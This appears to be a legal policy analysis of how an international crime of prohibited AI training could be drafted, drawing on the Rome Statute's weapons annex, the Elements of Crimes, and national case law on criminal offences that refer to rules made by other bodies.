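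According to a United Nations press release (1998), the officers of the conference proposed a compromise on 10 July. Their list included poison, poisonous gases, expanding bullets, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Other weapons could be added once they were subject to a comprehensive prohibition and the Assembly had made "a determination to that effect". Inter Press Service, a news agency, reported during the negotiations that several sides seemed willing to accept such a formula.

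The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 33rd Meeting* (1998) shows that few delegations were happy with the draft three days later. India called the omission of nuclear weapons a "shameful compromise". Syria found it incomprehensible that the draft banned chemical and biological weapons but not the most harmful weapons. The United States insisted that any change to the list must have the approval of every state whose nationals it would cover. The United States and Britain objected to the words "inherently indiscriminate". The British delegate, Franklin Berman, pointed out that the phrase would make it harder to add weapons later, because states might ban a weapon for some other reason. Samoa's delegate thought the provision on future weapons was "void of operational effect".

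By the end of the week, chemical and biological weapons had been dropped from the draft. According to William Schabas, whose explanation EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* repeats, states without nuclear weapons thought it hypocritical to exclude nuclear weapons alone, since chemical weapons were the poor man's equivalent. The final text kept the general description of cruel and indiscriminate weapons, but applied it only to weapons that were comprehensively prohibited and added to the Statute by formal amendment. Nuclear-armed states could accept this because the provision could not apply to their weapons unless other states first amended the Statute.

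On the last day, India tried to add all three kinds of weapon. Norway moved that the conference take no action on the proposal, and the motion passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions (United Nations, 1998). Many of the 114 states probably feared that reopening one bargain would bring down the whole treaty, so the vote does not prove that they all approved of the omission.

### Why states went around the annex

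In February 2009 Belgium circulated an informal proposal to put weapons in the annex. By October it had turned the draft annex into an ordinary amendment to Article 8 so that Article 121(5) would apply. Under that paragraph, an amendment to the definitions of crimes takes effect only for the states that accept it. Under Article 121(4), most other amendments take effect for all members once seven-eighths have ratified them. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) does not specify which rule governs the annex.

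If the seven-eighths rule applied, a court with 125 members would need 110 ratifications to add one weapon, and the addition would bind even the states that had refused it. If Article 121(5) applied, adding a weapon to the annex would take the same steps as creating a new crime. Either way the annex saves no time, and it requires states to show that a comprehensive prohibition already exists, which a direct amendment does not. This was useful for blinding lasers, because the protocol banning them had only 94 parties in 2009, fewer than half the world's states.

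Belgium and its co-sponsors divided their proposals into three amendments. The first extended the existing bans on poison, gas and expanding bullets to civil wars, and states adopted it at a review conference in 2010. The other two covered five more kinds of weapon. In December 2017, the Assembly of States Parties added three of these to Article 8 through its *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017): biological weapons, weapons that injure by undetectable fragments, and lasers designed to blind.

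The Assembly adopted these amendments by consensus, but its *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2017) records that some delegations doubted the need for more weapons crimes and that one disassociated itself from the decision. States could not agree on landmines and left them on the agenda.

Few states have ratified the amendments that created the new crimes. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* lists 27 parties to the biological weapons amendment, and the United Nations' *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* lists 25 to the fragments amendment. The Assembly's *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) lists 20 to the lasers amendment as of November 2024. Poland has since accepted all three, in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2026) and its companion notices on fragments and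 lasers.

| Weapon in Belgium's second and third amendments | Parties to the treaty banning it, July 2009 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 188 | No amendment |
| Biological weapons | 163 | Added in 2017; at least 28 acceptances |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 156 | No amendment |
| Undetectable fragments | 106 | Added in 2017; at least 26 acceptances |
| Blinding lasers | 94 | Added in 2017; at least 21 acceptances |

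Fewer than a quarter of the Court's members have accepted any of these amendments, more than eight years after the Assembly adopted them. The number of states that had banned a weapon did not predict whether using it would become a crime. The proposal to criminalize the use of landmines failed, although far more states had banned landmines than had banned blinding lasers. It probably failed because more armies still wanted to use landmines. Supporters of making prohibited AI development a crime should expect the same difficulty with any technology that governments consider useful.

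Belgium's 2009 proposal would have punished the use of weapons "as defined by and in violation of" the treaties that banned them, so readers would have needed those treaties to understand the crime. The 2017 text defines each weapon itself. Belgium's proposal on chemical weapons would also have covered "any military preparations" to use them, which comes closer to an AI development offence than anything states adopted, since all three of the 2017 crimes require someone to have used the weapon.

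The 2017 resolution could also limit who can be tried. Normally the Court can try a crime committed in a member state whatever the nationality of the accused. But the resolution records an understanding that states outside the Statute will get the same protection as members that have not accepted the amendment. *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* (2018), a post on Opinio Juris by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, disputes this. Suppose Norway accepted an AI crime with the same understanding attached, and an American engineer trained a forbidden model in a Norwegian data centre. If the understanding held, the Court could try a Norwegian colleague who did the same work, but not the engineer or any other American or Chinese national.

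### Do the older words cover chemical weapons?

Chemical weapons are in neither the annex nor the 2017 amendments, but two older clauses of Article 8 might cover them. One bans "poison or poisoned weapons", and the other bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials or devices. Everyone agrees that the Court could try a commander who deliberately used sarin, a nerve agent, against civilians, because attacking civilians is a war crime with any weapon. The dispute is over whether it could try a commander who used sarin only against enemy soldiers.

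Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, argued in *Can the ICC Prosecute for Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria?* (2013) that these clauses do cover chemical weapons. In ordinary usage, "poisonous" and "toxic" mean much the same. The ban on gases also takes its wording from the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and states intended the Protocol to cover chemical weapons. If the clause did not cover them, it would have little obvious purpose. Akande thought the negotiating history should matter only if the words were unclear.

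Alex Whiting, a former prosecutor at the Court, agreed in Just Security's *The International Criminal Court, the Islamic State, and Chemical Weapons*. He thought it nearly impossible to establish what 120 states had intended in 1998. In his view, the plain words cover most, if not all, chemical and biological weapons.

Heller thinks this gives prosecutors what states deliberately withheld. In *Syria, Chemical Weapons, and the Incoherence of the VCLT* (2013), he accepted that Akande had applied the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation correctly, but called the rules incoherent if they produced that result. He suggested avoiding it through Article 31(4), which gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, and argued that states had intended "poison" to exclude chemical weapons.

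Heller went further two years later in *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons*. He argued that all 120 states that voted for the Statute knew the proposal to name these weapons had failed, and that his opponents could not identify one state that believed using them was a crime anyway. Although he would like the Statute to ban these weapons, he also warned that nuclear-armed states would be less willing to join a court that read "poisonous" so broadly, since exposure to nuclear material causes radiation poisoning.

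The record gives Heller some support. The draft of 10 July listed poisonous gases and chemical weapons separately, which suggests that its drafters thought the two were different. After the vote, India complained that the Statute listed no weapon of mass destruction, according to the Acronym Institute (1998). But India had just lost its own amendment and had reason to describe the text unfavourably.

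Akande still has the better argument about lethal gas. Deleting one item from a list does not narrow the items that remain. The 1993 convention defines chemical weapons broadly enough to include some equipment for delivering them, so the deleted item may have covered things that the ban on gases did not. The Elements of Crimes, which member states adopted in 2002, also defines the forbidden gases by their "asphyxiating or toxic properties", and sarin fits that description.

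Whiting's extension of the argument to biological weapons is less convincing. If the older clauses already covered most biological weapons, states had little reason to add a separate crime in 2017. Heller could make the same point about Belgium's proposal on chemical weapons, but states did not adopt it, perhaps because some thought the ban on gases was enough.

If states had filled the annex, prosecutors would not need the older clauses. Because it is empty, a defence lawyer can argue that states created an annex for weapons like sarin and then chose not to list sarin. If judges found the older clauses ambiguous, Article 22(2) would require them to accept the defence's reading.

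The ban on gases has nevertheless continued to cover new weapons. German chemists first made sarin in 1938, thirteen years after the Geneva Protocol, yet the Protocol's wording easily describes it. A commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces quotes a United Nations resolution on the Protocol that applies "regardless of any technical developments". The wording has lasted because it describes a gas's effects on people, which scientists can test for. Nobody has yet found an equally testable description of dangerous AI.

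### Could the model work for AI?

Article 8(2)(b)(xx) could not cover AI development even if states filled the annex, because it applies to "employing" weapons in a war between states. A company that trains a model in peacetime has not employed a weapon, and the model may not be one. At most, the clause could cover the use of a particular AI weapon, such as a drone that chooses its own targets. It would not cover that use in a civil war, because Article 8 has no matching clause for civil wars. To punish development, states would have to write a new crime with its own annex.

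If drafters copied the requirement of a comprehensive prohibition, states would first need a treaty banning the AI systems in question, and none exists. Waiting for one would let governments settle the technical definitions before anyone faced prison and would give developers years of warning. But the criminal law could not then prohibit these systems before a treaty did. If the United States or China stayed out of the treaty, defendants would argue that the prohibition was not comprehensive.

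The landmine treaty shows that a ban can also weaken after most states have accepted it. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) warns that withdrawals and breaches threaten decades of progress. Latvia co-sponsored Belgium's 2009 proposal to make using landmines a war crime, then left the treaty in 2025. If an AI annex listed a type of system that nearly every state had banned, and a dozen states later withdrew from the ban, a developer could argue that the system was no longer "the subject of a comprehensive prohibition", even though the annex still listed it. Drafters should specify whether the prohibition must exist when states list the system or when the accused builds it.

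The amendment procedure would be too slow for a compute limit. Some treaties let their members change a list without ratifying a new agreement, but the Rome Statute gives the Assembly no such power over its crimes. The 2017 amendments first took effect in April 2020, for Luxembourg, just over eleven years after Belgium circulated its first draft in February 2009.

If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, as assumed before, it would fall by a factor of 2¹¹, or about 2,000, over eleven years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed at the start would by the end allow a model as capable as one that had originally needed 2 × 10²⁷, twice the loosest training limit in the 2025 proposals. States in a hurry could act much sooner than they did over blinding lasers, but even in fifteen months the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2.4.

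An unfinished annex could also make the rest of an AI crime harder to apply. Suppose an early draft bans both training a model above the limit and distilling a small model from such a model. States cannot agree on distillation, so they delete that ban and promise to cover distillation in an annex, which they never adopt. The final crime covers anyone who trains a model "using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, directly or indirectly". A prosecutor then charges a developer who distilled a small model from a much larger one.

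Judges following Akande's approach would start with the text. They might well convict, because distillation is a form of training and the small model indirectly used the computing that produced the large one. Judges following Heller's approach would acquit, because states had considered distillation and taken it out. Drafters could prevent the dispute by stating whether the general words cover matters left for the annex.

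The simplest safeguard against an empty annex is to adopt the crime and its first list together. The article could also contain a working definition that applies until states agree on a list. Both require states to decide at the start what the crime covers, a decision that an annex lets them postpone. In 1998 states left the weapons annex empty because they could not agree on its contents, so requiring a complete list might mean that they adopt no AI crime at all. However, an article with an empty annex would not let the prosecutor charge anyone either.

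## The Elements of Crimes as a place for technical detail

States need national ratifications, which can take years, to fill an annex or amend the Rome Statute. They can change the Elements of Crimes by a single vote of the Assembly of States Parties, so the Elements look like a better place for a compute limit or the rules for measuring one. Using them this way depends on whether the Elements can alter a crime or only explain it, and the Court's judges have disagreed about that.

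### How states change the Elements

Under Article 9, any member state, the prosecutor, or an absolute majority of the judges (ten of the eighteen) may propose a change to the Elements. Two-thirds of the Assembly's members must then vote for it, but no parliament has to ratify it. Mark Klamberg points out, in a commentary on the Statute published by the Case Matrix Network, that this means two-thirds of all members, not just those present. With 125 members, a proposal therefore needs 84 votes, and a government's absence has the same effect as a vote against.

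Article 9 also limits the role of the Elements. They "shall assist the Court in the interpretation and application" of the articles that define the crimes, and they must be consistent with the Statute. The 1998 text of Article 9 listed only Articles 6, 7 and 8, and states later added Article 8 *bis*, on aggression. If states put an AI crime in a new article, they would have to add that article to the list too.

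Article 21 seems to give the Elements more force. It says that the Court "shall apply" them "in the first place", alongside the Statute and the Rules of Procedure and Evidence. A judge may consult an aid to interpretation and then decide against it, but must follow law that the Court has to apply. In *The International Criminal Court and the Crime of Genocide*, Kaul (2010), the judge who dissented in the Kenyan case, recalled that the United States and a few other countries had insisted on having Elements, which are binding in their own legal systems. He wrote that the Court's version is "not as such binding upon the judges", but left it to the Court's later practice to determine whether the exact wording could bind them.

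### From nine words to five elements

Article 6(d) of the Statute describes one form of genocide in nine words: "Imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". The International Criminal Court's Elements turn this phrase, together with the general definition of genocide, into five things the prosecution must prove:

1. The accused imposed certain measures on one or more people.
2. Those people belonged to a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group.
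3. The accused intended to destroy that group, in whole or in part.
4. The purpose of the measures was to prevent births within the group.
5. The act belonged to "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group, or was capable of destroying the group by itself.

The Elements of genocide mostly spell out what Article 6 of the Rome Statute already contains, and they add useful detail, such as that one victim is enough. But they also refer to a pattern of similar conduct, which Article 6 does not mention. A doctor who secretly sterilised one patient, acting alone and hoping to destroy the patient's people, would seem to meet the definition in the Statute but not the one in the Elements.

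### The Al Bashir decision

In July 2008 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor asked for a warrant to arrest Omar Al Bashir, then president of Sudan, over his government's campaign in Darfur. The charges included three counts of genocide against the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. Three pre-trial judges ruled on the request in *Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2009), with Akua Kuenyehia and Sylvia Steiner in the majority and Anita Ušacka partly dissenting.

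The majority noted that the 1948 Genocide Convention does not require a pattern of conduct. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had held that killing one person could be genocide if the killer intended to destroy the group. But the majority read the Elements as requiring more than this, so that genocide is complete only when the conduct poses a threat to the group that is "concrete and real, as opposed to just being latent or hypothetical".

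The two judges then had to decide whether a requirement found only in the Elements bound them. The majority reasoned in International Criminal Court (2009) that judges must apply the Elements unless they find an "irreconcilable contradiction" with the Statute, in which case the Statute prevails. It relied on Article 21 and on the fact that states need the same two-thirds majority to amend the Elements as to amend the Rules of Procedure and Evidence. It also argued that the Elements exist to give people advance certainty about what each crime covers. That protection would be much weaker if judges were free to ignore them.

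The majority found that requiring a real threat did not in itself conflict with Article 6. It also considered that the requirement respected strict construction under Article 22(2) and suited a crime that lawyers traditionally regard as the gravest.

Ušacka thought the words "shall assist" showed that the Elements were only an aid. She cited Herman von Hebel's account of the negotiations, in which binding Elements never had majority support. She also thought Article 22(2) did not support the majority of the Chamber, because it concerns the definition of a crime and only the Statute defines crimes. But she did not decide whether the extra requirement was consistent with Article 6. She took a "manifest pattern" to mean a clear and systematic pattern of conduct, and thought the evidence from Darfur showed one.

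This disagreement did not affect the outcome. The majority left genocide out of the warrant because it found too little evidence that the Sudanese government intended to destroy the three groups. The prosecutor successfully appealed against the standard of proof the majority had used, and in 2010 the Court issued a second warrant covering all three genocide counts. The majority's view of the Elements is weak authority because two pre-trial judges expressed it on a point the prosecutor had already conceded, and they did not need it to reach their decision.

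### Clarification or amendment?

Many lawyers doubt that the Elements can add a requirement. Klamberg concludes from the negotiating history that they are persuasive but not binding. Paul Behrens, in the same Case Matrix Network commentary, calls the pattern requirement "problematic" and cites Otto Triffterer's view that it conflicts with Article 9. In 2004 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal also refused to read the requirement into genocide, because it did not reflect customary law when the accused, Radislav Krstić, committed his crimes.

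Kreß (2009), in *The Crime of Genocide and Contextual Elements*, argues that the Elements clarified genocide without amending it. The negotiators of the 1948 convention never seriously considered covering conduct that posed no real danger to a group, and Kreß thinks the Elements show that states still understood the crime this way. He admits that the acts listed in Article 6 give no basis for the pattern requirement, so he derives it from the word "intent", reasoning that a lone attacker without the means to destroy a group may hope to destroy it but does not realistically intend to. Kreß also thinks the majority's phrase "concrete threat" set the threshold too high.

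This defence would only partly help drafters of an AI crime. The Elements can plausibly clarify "intent" because the word can have more than one meaning, but they would have nothing to clarify in a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP once the method of counting is settled.

Later opinions have not settled whether the Elements may add a requirement on which the Statute is silent. Schabas reports that Judge Herrera Carbuccia, dissenting in the Ruto case in 2016, wanted judges to read the Elements consistently with the Statute and with human rights. That puts the Statute above the Elements but leaves the question open. Grover treats the role of the Elements as one of the dilemmas that lawyers must address before developing a method for interpreting the Court's crimes.

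### Narrowing and enlarging a crime

The pattern requirement in the Elements narrowed the crime of genocide. Anyone guilty under the Elements would also be guilty under Article 6 by itself, but the doctor acting alone might be guilty under Article 6 but not under the Elements. The Elements would enlarge a crime if they led a court to convict someone whose conduct fell outside the words of the Statute.

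Article 22 is a much greater obstacle to Elements that enlarge a crime than to Elements that narrow it. If the Elements enlarge a crime, a court would convict people of conduct that the Statute did not make criminal. If they narrow it, people already had notice from the Statute of everything that remains punishable. But Article 9 requires the Elements to be consistent with the Statute in either case, so Elements that left almost nothing of a crime could breach Article 9 even though no defendant would object.

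Amended Elements have to be compared with the Statute, not with the previous version of the Elements. If the Assembly deleted the pattern requirement, a court could convict more people of genocide than before, but nobody whose conduct fell outside Article 6. The change would still apply only to later conduct, because the general introduction to the Elements, reproduced in the United Nations' *Corte penale internazionale* (2000), makes the Statute's general principles applicable to them, including the ban on retroactive crimes.

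### Counting FLOP in the Elements

Suppose a new article makes it a crime to knowingly train a model "using more than 10²⁶ FLOP" without authorisation, and states add the article to the list in Article 9. The Elements could then specify how to count FLOP, for instance by stating that an estimate of training compute should include only the parameters a model uses for each token. That choice changed the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of eighteen. This is an ordinary use of the Elements, because it helps judges apply the Statute's limit without changing it.

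Other counting rules would move the limit. If the Elements counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, a developer could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ of them and report a total of 8 × 10²⁵. If the Assembly later decided to count each one in full, a training run of the same size would become a crime, just as if the Assembly had halved the limit. The change would probably be lawful for future runs, because an 8-bit floating-point operation is still a floating-point operation. The discount had narrowed the crime, and abolishing it would only restore the limit in the Statute.

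By contrast, counting a 32-bit operation as two would enlarge the crime unless the Statute itself defined FLOP as 16-bit equivalents. A developer who performed 6 × 10²⁵ 32-bit operations would have a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ and could face prison, although the actual number of operations was well below the limit.

The Elements might also say that "training" includes merging two finished models, which would count against the developer in the earlier hypothetical. Judges who followed the *Al Bashir* majority could accept this, since the word "training" can be read that broadly without contradiction. A judge who agreed with Ušacka would look only to the Statute for the definition, might find it ambiguous, and would then have to choose the meaning that favoured the developer. Drafters would be safer listing in the Statute the activities that count as training and leaving only the arithmetic to the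 Elements.

### A number set by the Assembly

Drafters could instead leave the number out of the Statute. The article would prohibit training "above the level set by the Assembly", and the Elements would set that level at 10²⁶ FLOP. The two texts would not contradict each other, but the Elements would be supplying an essential part of the crime rather than helping to interpret the article, because nobody could derive the number from the article's words.

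This is awkward if the Elements are merely persuasive, as Klamberg believes. A judge who was not persuaded by 10²⁶ would have no other limit to apply. The simplest solution is for the article itself to make the level stated in the Elements binding. The number would then get its force from the Statute, which would largely meet Ušacka's objection. (National and human rights courts have their own rules on how far a criminal law may leave its content to another body.)

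The article's exact wording would also affect how many states had to agree. If it mentioned the Assembly but not the Elements, the Assembly might be able to set the limit under its ordinary voting rule in Article 112. That rule requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of a majority of all members. With 125 members, 63 could hold a valid vote and 42 of them could set the limit, which is half the number needed to change the Elements.

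If the Assembly never agreed on a number, nobody could be convicted, because judges could not invent one. The crime would then be as unusable as the one that depends on the weapons annex, although the Assembly could bring it into use with a single vote.

### Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵

As training methods improve, the Assembly may want to lower the limit. If the Statute itself sets the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the Elements cannot lower it to 10²⁵. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not use "more than 10²⁶" on any reading, so convicting the developer would breach Article 22 even if every member state had voted for the change. The *Al Bashir* majority would presumably have found an irreconcilable contradiction between the Elements and the Statute.

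Raising the limit through the Elements would also be doubtful. If the Statute set the limit at 10²⁵ and the Elements set it at 10²⁶, the Elements would deprive the Statute's figure of any effect. Supporters could compare the higher figure with the pattern requirement for genocide, since both make the prosecution prove something more, but Article 6 has no wording on patterns for that requirement to displace.

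A judge who disregarded the higher number might convict a developer who had relied on it, which would be plainly unfair. The majority's argument about certainty is strongest here. One solution would be to treat the Elements as binding when they favour the accused and as advisory otherwise. Article 9 does not draw this distinction, but it would fit the purpose of Article 22 well.

If the Statute leaves the level to the Assembly, lowering it to 10²⁵ is consistent with both articles, as long as the new level applies only to later conduct. The Assembly would criminalize more conduct, but only as the Statute allowed.

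National courts would not necessarily change thresholds when the Court did. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2004) copied the Elements into British regulations as the Assembly had adopted them on 9 September 2002. If Britain did the same for an AI crime, its courts would keep using 10²⁶ until a minister issued new regulations, even after the Court in The Hague had begun to use 10²⁵.

### States that never accepted the lower limit

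The main objection to lowering the limit by vote is that 84 states could impose a stricter crime on the other 41. Changing the Elements would bypass Article 121(5), which protects states from new definitions of crimes they have not accepted. An engineer who used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could become an international criminal even if their government had voted against the new limit and their parliament had never considered it. Members without AI companies might outvote members that have them, such as Britain, France and Japan. The pattern requirement for genocide did not raise this problem, because it narrowed the crime and so exposed nobody to a new risk of prison.

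Supporters can reply that the Statute could authorise the Assembly to change the number. States that ratified the AI article would agree to this in advance, and Article 121(5) would still protect those that did not ratify it. This answers the formal objection, since governments often join organisations whose majority decisions they may later dislike. But a government can agree to a procedure without agreeing to every possible result. A government that accepted a crime aimed at a few enormous training runs might be shocked if the Assembly lowered the limit to 10²² FLOP and exposed university researchers to prosecution.

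Drafters could reduce this danger by writing a minimum into the Statute, for example by barring the Assembly from setting the limit below 10²⁵ FLOP. Each parliament would then know before ratifying the article how far the crime could eventually reach. However, if the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, the Assembly would have to lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three years to keep covering models with the same capability. Any further reduction would require a full amendment to the Statute.

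## Criminal laws that refer to rules made by another body

If the Rome Statute banned training a model above a level set by the Assembly, the ban would be an offence by reference, a criminal provision whose content partly depends on another text. National laws often include such offences. For example, a drug law may punish anyone who sells a "controlled substance" and list the substances in a schedule that a minister can change. Courts have ruled on these laws for decades, and their rulings suggest how far an AI crime could rely on a technical annex.

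### Static and dynamic references

A static reference adopts another text as it stood on a fixed date. Suppose a statute bans training a model with more compute than "the limit in the Annex as of 1 January 2027", and that limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. If officials later lower the limit in the Annex to 10²⁵, the criminal threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature amends the statute. A dynamic reference adopts the other text as later amended. If the statute instead referred to "the limit in the Annex as amended from time to time", the officials' decision would also lower the criminal threshold, without a new vote in the legislature.

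Courts have little trouble with static references, because the legislature knows what it is adopting. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016) warns that with a dynamic reference the legislature may no longer control the content of its own law. Australia also restricts dynamic references. Under the Australian Parliament's *Guideline on incorporation*, regulations can generally adopt later versions of outside documents, such as technical standards, only if an Act specifically allows it. But the drafters of an AI crime would probably want a dynamic reference, because a static one would tie the crime to a number that goes out of date.

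A dynamic reference raises two worries. The person it binds may be unable to find or understand the current rule, which is a problem of notice. The wrong body may also be deciding what is criminal, which is a problem of authority. Either problem can arise without the other. If a ministry invented its own crimes and advertised them widely, people would have notice of them even though the ministry lacked the authority to create them. They would have no notice of a criminal law that a parliament had the authority to pass but kept secret.

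### The European Court's advice to Armenia

Ten people died in unrest after Armenia's disputed 2008 presidential election, and President Robert Kocharyan declared a state of emergency. In 2018 prosecutors charged him with overthrowing the constitutional order. The newspaper Aravot (2020) reported that the criminal code defined this offence by referring to the opening articles of the constitution. Those articles set out broad principles such as the separation of powers. Armenia's Constitutional Court asked the European Court of Human Rights whether a crime could depend on such abstract provisions.

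In its advisory opinion of 29 May 2020, the European Court accepted in principle that criminal provisions may refer to other texts. It had surveyed 41 European states and found that all but two used this technique, according to *The Second Advisory Opinion by the Strasbourg Court under Protocol 16* (Vogiatzis, 2021). As a minimum, the Court required that the criminal provision and the text it refers to, read together, let people foresee what could make them liable, with legal advice if necessary. It thought the most effective way to achieve this is to make the reference explicit and put the elements of the offence in the criminal provision itself. It also said that the outside text "may not extend the scope of criminalisation" set by that provision. The court trying the case must still check whether the defendant could have foreseen liability.

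Strasbourg Observers' *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (2020) criticises the court's opinion as ambiguous, because calling one method the most effective implies that others would suffice, but the judges did not describe any. The opinion is also not binding. Armenia's Constitutional Court struck down the offence in March 2021, and the prosecution of Kocharyan on that charge ended. An offence can therefore be unacceptable even if the technique used to draft it is acceptable.

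### Beef labels and pork cartilage

On 15 March 2010, a Berlin kebab-meat producer had 60 kilograms of unlabelled fresh beef in its cold store and another 106 kilograms with incomplete labels. EU law required labels that allowed inspectors to trace beef back to the animal. A local court fined the head of the company €25,000.

The German statute punished breaches of EU beef-labelling rules with up to a year in prison, but only if a ministry regulation had declared the particular breach a crime. The regulation listed the criminal breaches in detail and cited specific versions of the EU rules, so anyone who looked it up could learn which missing numbers on a label were an offence.

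The Bundesverfassungsgericht nevertheless declared the penal clause void. A ministry may fill in the details of a crime, but parliament must decide which conduct is criminal. Here it had left that choice to the ministry, requiring only that punishment be necessary to enforce the EU rules. The judges treated this as a failure of certainty, since people must be able to foresee from the statute itself what it might punish. But a meat producer could easily have found the rule, so the decision makes more sense as a ruling on who may define a crime. The government had argued that specialists in the trade would know which EU rules the statute meant. That argument failed because parliament had not defined a crime that their expertise could clarify.

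Four years later the same court upheld a similar clause with a higher maximum sentence of three years in prison. In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020), prosecutors alleged that a company had sold minced pork made from pigs' larynxes. It contained cartilage that EU hygiene rules ban from meat products. A ministry regulation again determined which breaches were crimes. But this statute covered only EU rules that matched rules the ministry could have made under the statute itself, such as bans on certain substances in food production. The judges thought this left the ministry to settle only technical details. They also expected industrial food producers to follow a chain of references through several texts.

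A critic could fairly object that the ministry still chose which breaches to list. The two decisions show that a little extra guidance in the main statute can save an offence by reference, but it is still hard to predict how much is enough.

### Designer drugs

The drafters of an AI crime face much the same problem as American drug officials did in the early 1980s, when chemists could alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result lawfully. Adding the new drug to the official schedules usually took six to twelve months, by which time dealers could have moved on to another. In 1984 Congress allowed the Attorney General, after 30 days' public notice, to list a drug for up to 18 months.

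The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used this power to temporarily list a stimulant called Euphoria. While the listing was in force, DEA agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. The couple argued that Congress could not let the Attorney General decide what was a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld their convictions.

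Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a standard that the official must follow. The Toubys conceded that it had, but argued that criminal law required more specific guidance. The justices left that question open because they thought this statute would pass a stricter test anyway. The Attorney General had to find that listing the drug was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", after considering the pattern and scale of abuse and the risk to public health. To put a drug in the strictest schedule, he also had to find that it had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

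Defendants could also argue at trial that the listing was unlawful. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a separate opinion that Justice Harry Blackmun joined, thought the Constitution required this opportunity.

South Africa's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result in 2020 in a case brought by Jason Smit. The country's drug law let the justice minister amend its schedules by notice in the official gazette, and ministers had done so six times between 1996 and 2014, according to the South African government. In *Appeal for confirmation of the order of the High Court*, the court concluded that this gave the minister "plenary legislative power", in effect the same power as Parliament, and held the amendments invalid. The minister lacked the authority to ban the drugs even though the gazette had given people notice of the bans.

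American courts have since accepted far looser delegation than in *Touby*. Gregory Pheasant faced a criminal charge for riding an off-road vehicle on public land at night without a taillight. Congress had given the interior secretary a general power to regulate the use of public land and had made breaking those regulations a crime, but it had not mentioned taillights. A trial judge dismissed the charge, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated it in February 2025 and refused to apply a stricter test to crimes, according to the Cato Institute's *Pheasant v. United States*. The court declined to rehear the case that October, over two dissents (*USA v. Pheasant*, 2025).

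Pheasant asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the U.S. government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) urged it not to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports Pheasant. In *Congress Can’t Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes*, Cato lawyer Berry (2026) says the justices should stop agencies from creating crimes altogether.

The taillight case would be a poor model for an AI crime even if the ruling stands. The German judges require more precision from the legislature as the possible sentence rises, and a crime in the Rome Statute could carry 30 years or life.

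### Conditions for a lawful reference

These courts apply different constitutions, and the American appeals judges would accept much less than the German ones. But an offence by reference would have a good chance before any of them if it met four conditions:

1. The criminal provision itself describes the core of the wrong.
2. It limits what the other body may change, by setting criteria or a range.
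3. The other body publishes its rule before anyone has to obey it.
4. The provision identifies the other text clearly enough that readers know where to look and which version applies.

The first two conditions mainly protect authority, and the last two notice. A crime with heavy penalties should probably also meet Marshall's requirement that a defendant be able to argue that the other body exceeded its powers.

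An article that punished "any serious breach of the technical rules in the Annex" would fail at once. It would give the body that wrote the Annex the same free choice that the German ministry had. A better version might read:

> A person commits a crime by knowingly training an AI model, without authorisation, using more computation than the limit in Annex I. The Assembly may set the limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

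This would be fairly easy to follow. A university team planning a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not need to check the Annex. A company planning 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to check it, and one planning 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need authorisation whatever the Annex contained.

The range also gives some effect to the European Court's rule that the outside text may not extend the crime. If the article simply banned training above "the limit in the Annex", it would have no boundary of its own, so the Assembly could lower the limit to almost nothing and still claim that it had not extended the crime.

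A German judge might still ask what is wrong with training a model using more than a certain amount of computation. It is easy to see why the state bans dangerous drugs, but an amount of computation is not harmful in itself. Drafters could answer by adding that the model must be able to help make weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. If that were an element of the crime, prosecutors would have to prove it in every case and would face the same difficulties as with a capability definition.

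*Touby* suggests a way around this. The Attorney General had to find that the drug had a potential for abuse before listing it, but prosecutors did not have to prove this again to convict the Toubys. An AI article could likewise allow the Assembly to lower the limit only after finding, on published evidence, that models below the existing limit had one of the dangerous abilities. The vague words would then restrict the Assembly's power to change the limit, and developers would only have to comply with the number it set.

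The defence would need a right to challenge that finding. The Statute does not expressly let the Court's judges review the Assembly's technical decisions, so drafters would have to add this power. They should also specify whether the Assembly may delegate these decisions to an expert committee. The Drug Enforcement Administration could list the drug Euphoria only because the US statute allowed the Attorney General to delegate his functions.

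### A partly secret annex

An annex of capability tests is harder to publish than a compute limit. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to include correct answers about making one. Publishing the test would also make it easier to cheat on. States might therefore publish the name of the forbidden ability and the passing score, but keep the questions secret.

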